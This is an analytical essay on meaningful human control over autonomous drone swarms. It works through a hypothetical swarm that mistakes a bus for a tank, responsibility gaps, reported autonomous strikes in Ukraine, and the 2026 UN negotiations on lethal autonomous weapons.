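The swarm attacks the bus when it has six drones but not when it has five, even though no single camera's estimate of the chance that the bus is a tank exceeds 60%. The rule for combining estimates works when the drones' errors are independent, but here the same smoke causes errors in all the estimates. No drone has a rule to attack on weak evidence, and engineers who tested the swarm with five drones would never have seen it attack the bus.

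By Horowitz and Scharre's three elements, the main fault is in the testing. The commander consciously decided to launch, believing the swarm would attack only at 90% certainty. If nobody had tested the full swarm in smoke, that figure was misleading and the commander's control was less effective than it seemed. Engineers could test the full swarm in smoke, but they can't test every combination of swarm size, weather and surroundings. A commander could therefore satisfy all three elements as far as anyone reasonably can and still launch a swarm that attacks a bus.

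The swarm fails the tracking condition more clearly. The commander wanted to spare buses, but in smoke the drones attack buses as well as tanks. One mistake would not prove this failure, since a careful soldier can also misidentify a vehicle, but the swarm would repeat its mistake whenever enough drones had the same poor view.

Whether the swarm meets the tracing condition depends on what each person knew. An engineer who understood both the cameras and the combining rule could have foreseen the attack. But the camera team may know about smoke, the software team about the combining rule, and the commander about the bus route. Each could approve their part of the plan while no one was able to foresee the result.

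### Who answers for the attack?

When people suffer harm but nobody seems to be the right person to blame, philosophers call the problem a responsibility gap. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* describes four such gaps, which Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished in 2021. The attack on the bus could create all four.

| Gap | Who or what is missing | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person whom others can fairly blame | Each engineer wrote a reasonable rule, and the commander trusted the threshold |
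| Moral accountability | A person who can explain the decision | The commander can report the 92% estimate but not why it was wrong |
| Public accountability | An explanation from the authorities to citizens | The army can't tell the passengers' families why the drones attacked |
| Active responsibility | A person aware, able and motivated to prevent the harm | Nobody had the job of checking how the rules worked together |

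Adding a human supervisor does not necessarily close these gaps. Longo cites Sterz and colleagues (2024), who argue that effective oversight requires a supervisor with the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. An operator with five seconds to veto an attack and a screen that shows only "tank, 92%" has some power over the outcome but no information that would justify using it.

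The operator may get the blame for what a swarm does even without meaningful control over it. In 2019 Madeleine Elish called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Investigators may look no further than the operator, who was closest to the event and gave the last command.

Verbruggen has the same worry about swarms. People who supervise many machines at once could feel less responsible, while their superiors still hold them accountable for weapons they struggle to control. Yet Verbruggen also insists that people must remain completely accountable for what autonomous systems do. Both views can hold only if people other than the operator are also responsible.

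Longo proposes that organisations list in advance what each role answers for. Interface engineers would answer for showing uncertainty honestly, operators for monitoring and intervening, commanders for the mission's aims and acceptable risks, and the organisation for training and procedures. To cover the attack on the bus, organisations would also have to list who answers for testing how the drones combine their estimates. Longo notes that spreading responsibility is not a new problem, since armed forces already divide targeting decisions among many people, but that they need to assign responsibility explicitly.

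Investigators would also have to treat different kinds of failure differently. Longo, drawing on the philosopher Maureen Sie, distinguishes between people who were overloaded or incompetent, people who culpably broke a rule, and people who reasonably disagreed about the rule. The overloaded commanders at Fort Campbell would belong in the first group, and punishing them would do little to prevent the next overload.

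All of this depends on records. In a decentralized swarm, each drone may hold part of the evidence about what it saw and what its neighbours reported. An attack drone that explodes destroys its part unless it has already sent a copy. The swarm could transmit its records continuously, but this would use scarce radio capacity and fail under jamming.

### Is control before launch enough?

One view is that people exercise enough control by choosing the rules, area and duration before launch. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt is a prominent defender. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) summarises this view as holding that people who deploy an autonomous weapon remain responsible for what it does, including how well it takes precautions to protect civilians.

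Horowitz and Scharre support this side with an argument from history. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and other experts, said that commanders must have full awareness of the target area and be able to abort an attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that people have used weapons without such awareness since the catapult, whose stones couldn't be called back once thrown. They argue that we can't identify what is new about autonomy by using a standard that almost no past weapon meets.

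The other side requires the user to understand the weapon in its actual surroundings and limit its effects. *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, says that users need a working understanding of what might trigger an attack, knowledge of the place where the weapon will operate, and the ability to limit its targets, area and duration. Kayser and Pletsch want a ban on weapons that make any of these impossible, and on autonomous weapons that target people.

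The Red Cross, quoted by Kayser and Pletsch, says the user must have enough situational awareness "to anticipate the effects of an attack". In its 2021 recommendations, it also asked for rules to ensure that people can supervise autonomous weapons and deactivate them in time. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that it has called for a complete ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. A user could meet all three PAX requirements before launch, and Horowitz and Scharre also require users to know the target and its surroundings. Much of the disagreement is about how long that knowledge stays valid. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers about 40 metres while a shell is in the air for 30 seconds, but can cover five kilometres while a swarm searches for an hour. An area that a commander correctly judged to be empty could therefore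 be occupied by the time the drones attack.

In a paper hosted by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Verbruggen gives another reason to reject the comparison with a thrown stone. Verbruggen argues that a swarm is a group of platforms rather than a munition, because it can take countless different actions after launch and its members react to one another, and concludes that people need some control after launch. Aircraft crews usually check whether the situation has changed before they attack, but slow communication links and simple sensors make that check harder for a swarm's operator.

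Control before launch can also vary in quality. Verbruggen compares two American air defence systems. Aegis commanders write rules for each mission, while Patriot operators choose from modes the designers programmed. In 2003 a Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots. That doesn't prove preset modes were to blame, but a mode that somebody wrote years earlier is weak evidence of what today's commander intended. The same is true of a ready-made tactic that an operator picks from a swarm's library.

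In *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, Hälterlein (2025) doubts that either a supervisor who can abort the mission or careful programming can eliminate unintended attacks, because a small change can have an uncertain effect on the whole swarm. Hälterlein suggests that people and swarms act together, and that the law should find ways to govern this shared agency instead of asking only whether the human or the machine was in control.

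The warning is sound, but any weapon can lead to unintended attacks, so it is more useful to ask how likely they are. Emergent behaviour also varies in predictability, and engineers can prove that some swarms, whatever their size, will avoid particular failures. Hälterlein doesn't say how the law should divide blame when agency is shared, given that a court can punish a commander or order a company to pay compensation but can't punish a swarm.

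Setting limits before launch seems to give enough human control over a short attack in a small, well-observed area, by a swarm that engineers have tested at full size. The case for control during the operation is stronger when the mission is longer or the surroundings change. A stop button gives the operator little control if jamming blocks the signal, whereas a permission that expires preserves some control even without a working link.

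### Strikes in Ukraine and a trial in Sweden

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, disclosed to New Scientist a 2024 test in which autonomous drones may have killed soldiers without a person choosing the targets. According to InternetUA, quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to a "Terminator" mode meant to find and attack any target in a chosen area. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that the test involved ten drones and caused at least two deaths.

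The evidence is thin. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying the drones had no video feed or other link to an operator. InternetUA reports that people later flew piloted drones over the area, found a couple of dead Russian soldiers and concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. In August, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still described the strike as unconfirmed and placed it near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut.

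Castellanos-Jankiewicz calls the ten drones a swarm, but none of these accounts describes them exchanging information or reacting to one another. The drones may have been ten separate weapons sent to the same place, so the test is poor evidence about decentralized swarms.

The test shows that a predictable weapon can still fail the tracking condition. Kokhanovskyy said that everything the drones found in the area would die, so he expected to know the result in advance. The people who launched them may well have met the tracing condition, because they understood what the drones were for. But a drone that attacks everything can't respond differently to a soldier who is fighting and one who is surrendering. Kayser and Pletsch want a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which would also cover the test. On Schmitt's side of the dispute, the test's legality would depend largely on how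 sure the commander was that nobody protected by law could be in the area.

The July 2026 strike in Zaporizhzhia involved a single drone, not a swarm. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, Russian operators programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. It steered itself using a commercially available Nvidia chip, and a forensic examination showed that it had no link to an operator. It failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians, killing three.

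Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended those deaths, since the operators chose a type of target and not a particular victim. The question matters because criminal law generally requires intent. A commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if a weapon kills in an unforeseeable way while nobody can observe it. But these deaths may have been foreseeable. The operators sent an explosive drone to a petrol station, and anyone testing it should have considered the risk that it would hit a building on the way. A court could examine whether they took proper precautions without deciding which person the drone had selected as a target.

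Jamming makes it difficult to examine a drone's actions afterward. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that when a drone loses its link, nobody may be able to verify what it saw or targeted. An investigator might then be unable to tell whether a bad order or a software failure was to blame. In a swarm, messages between the drones could also be the cause.

The Swedish drone with the human-drawn map was also a single machine in a trial. The map let a person control where the drone could act, which meets part of the PAX requirement to limit a weapon's area. It would give less control over a swarm. Such a map would have kept the six drones that attacked the bus within its boundary, but it would not have corrected their shared mistake.

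The best candidate for a swarm used in combat is Legion-X, made by the Israeli company Elbit Systems. Hälterlein reports that Israeli forces used it in May 2021 to search for targets and relay information. Elbit says the system has adaptive collective behaviour. According to Kayser and Pletsch, an operator had to approve any attack on a target that the swarm found, although Elbit could remove this step in future. Approval gives the operator a real decision, but only about the targets the swarm presents. Public accounts don't show how much the drones coordinated among themselves or how carefully operators checked the targets.

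### What the rules require

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It avoids the phrase "meaningful human control" and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz and Scharre summarise what the 2012 edition asks for:

- **Predicting:** tests in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts, and training for operators.
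- **Limiting:** time constraints on what the system does.
- **Deactivating:** clear procedures by which trained operators can switch functions on and off.

The summary also includes safety features in hardware and software, and protection against tampering and cyber-attacks. Nothing in it deals specifically with swarms. Realistic testing could have exposed the mistake about the bus, but only if testers knew to use the full number of drones. A procedure for switching off one weapon is not enough for a swarm whose members may miss the order.

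Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a group of government experts worked from a draft known as the rolling text. Reuters reported in March 2026 that the draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". Russia, the United States and others opposed new binding rules, arguing that existing law is sufficient.

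The word "meaningful" seems to have fallen out of favor in these talks. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a discussion at the group's last session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. The alternative, "appropriate", leaves each government more room to decide how much control is enough, though the choice of adjective matters less than what the rules require.

The 18 December version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of "one or more weapons" and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The draft doesn't name swarms, but this definition could cover them. Ten cooperating drones could count as one weapon, which would let lawyers examine the behaviour of the whole group. But a swarm whose operator must approve every attack, as with Legion-X, would probably fall outside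 the definition. So would an unarmed swarm that supplies targets to other weapons, even though its mistakes could also kill people.

The experts agreed on their final report in September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries supported it. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, the report covers human control both before and during deployment, so it goes further than the view that choices before launch are enough. But once jamming cuts the link, the choices made before launch are the only human control left. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also objects that the report assigns no responsibility to the companies that build the weapons.

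The convention's members then met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how they weakened the proposal over five days. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. At about 2 a.m. on the last day, 21 November, the draft still proposed to negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and by 3:30 a.m. the draft no longer contained either.

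The countries finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it will contain or whether it will be legally binding. Because the convention works by consensus, any one country can block a binding text. Løvold, who favours a treaty, considers the outcome a failure, which is reasonable if the aim was a commitment to binding rules. The agreement keeps the talks going, but it sets no standard for predicting, limiting or deactivating a weapon, and none for swarms.

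If governments write rules for swarms, they will have to cover two relationships that Verbruggen distinguishes, between the operator and the swarm and between each drone and the rest of the group. Requiring a person to approve every target would deal with the first, but the drones could still decide among themselves how to attack, including how many take part, which direction they come from and whether others follow if the first ones miss.
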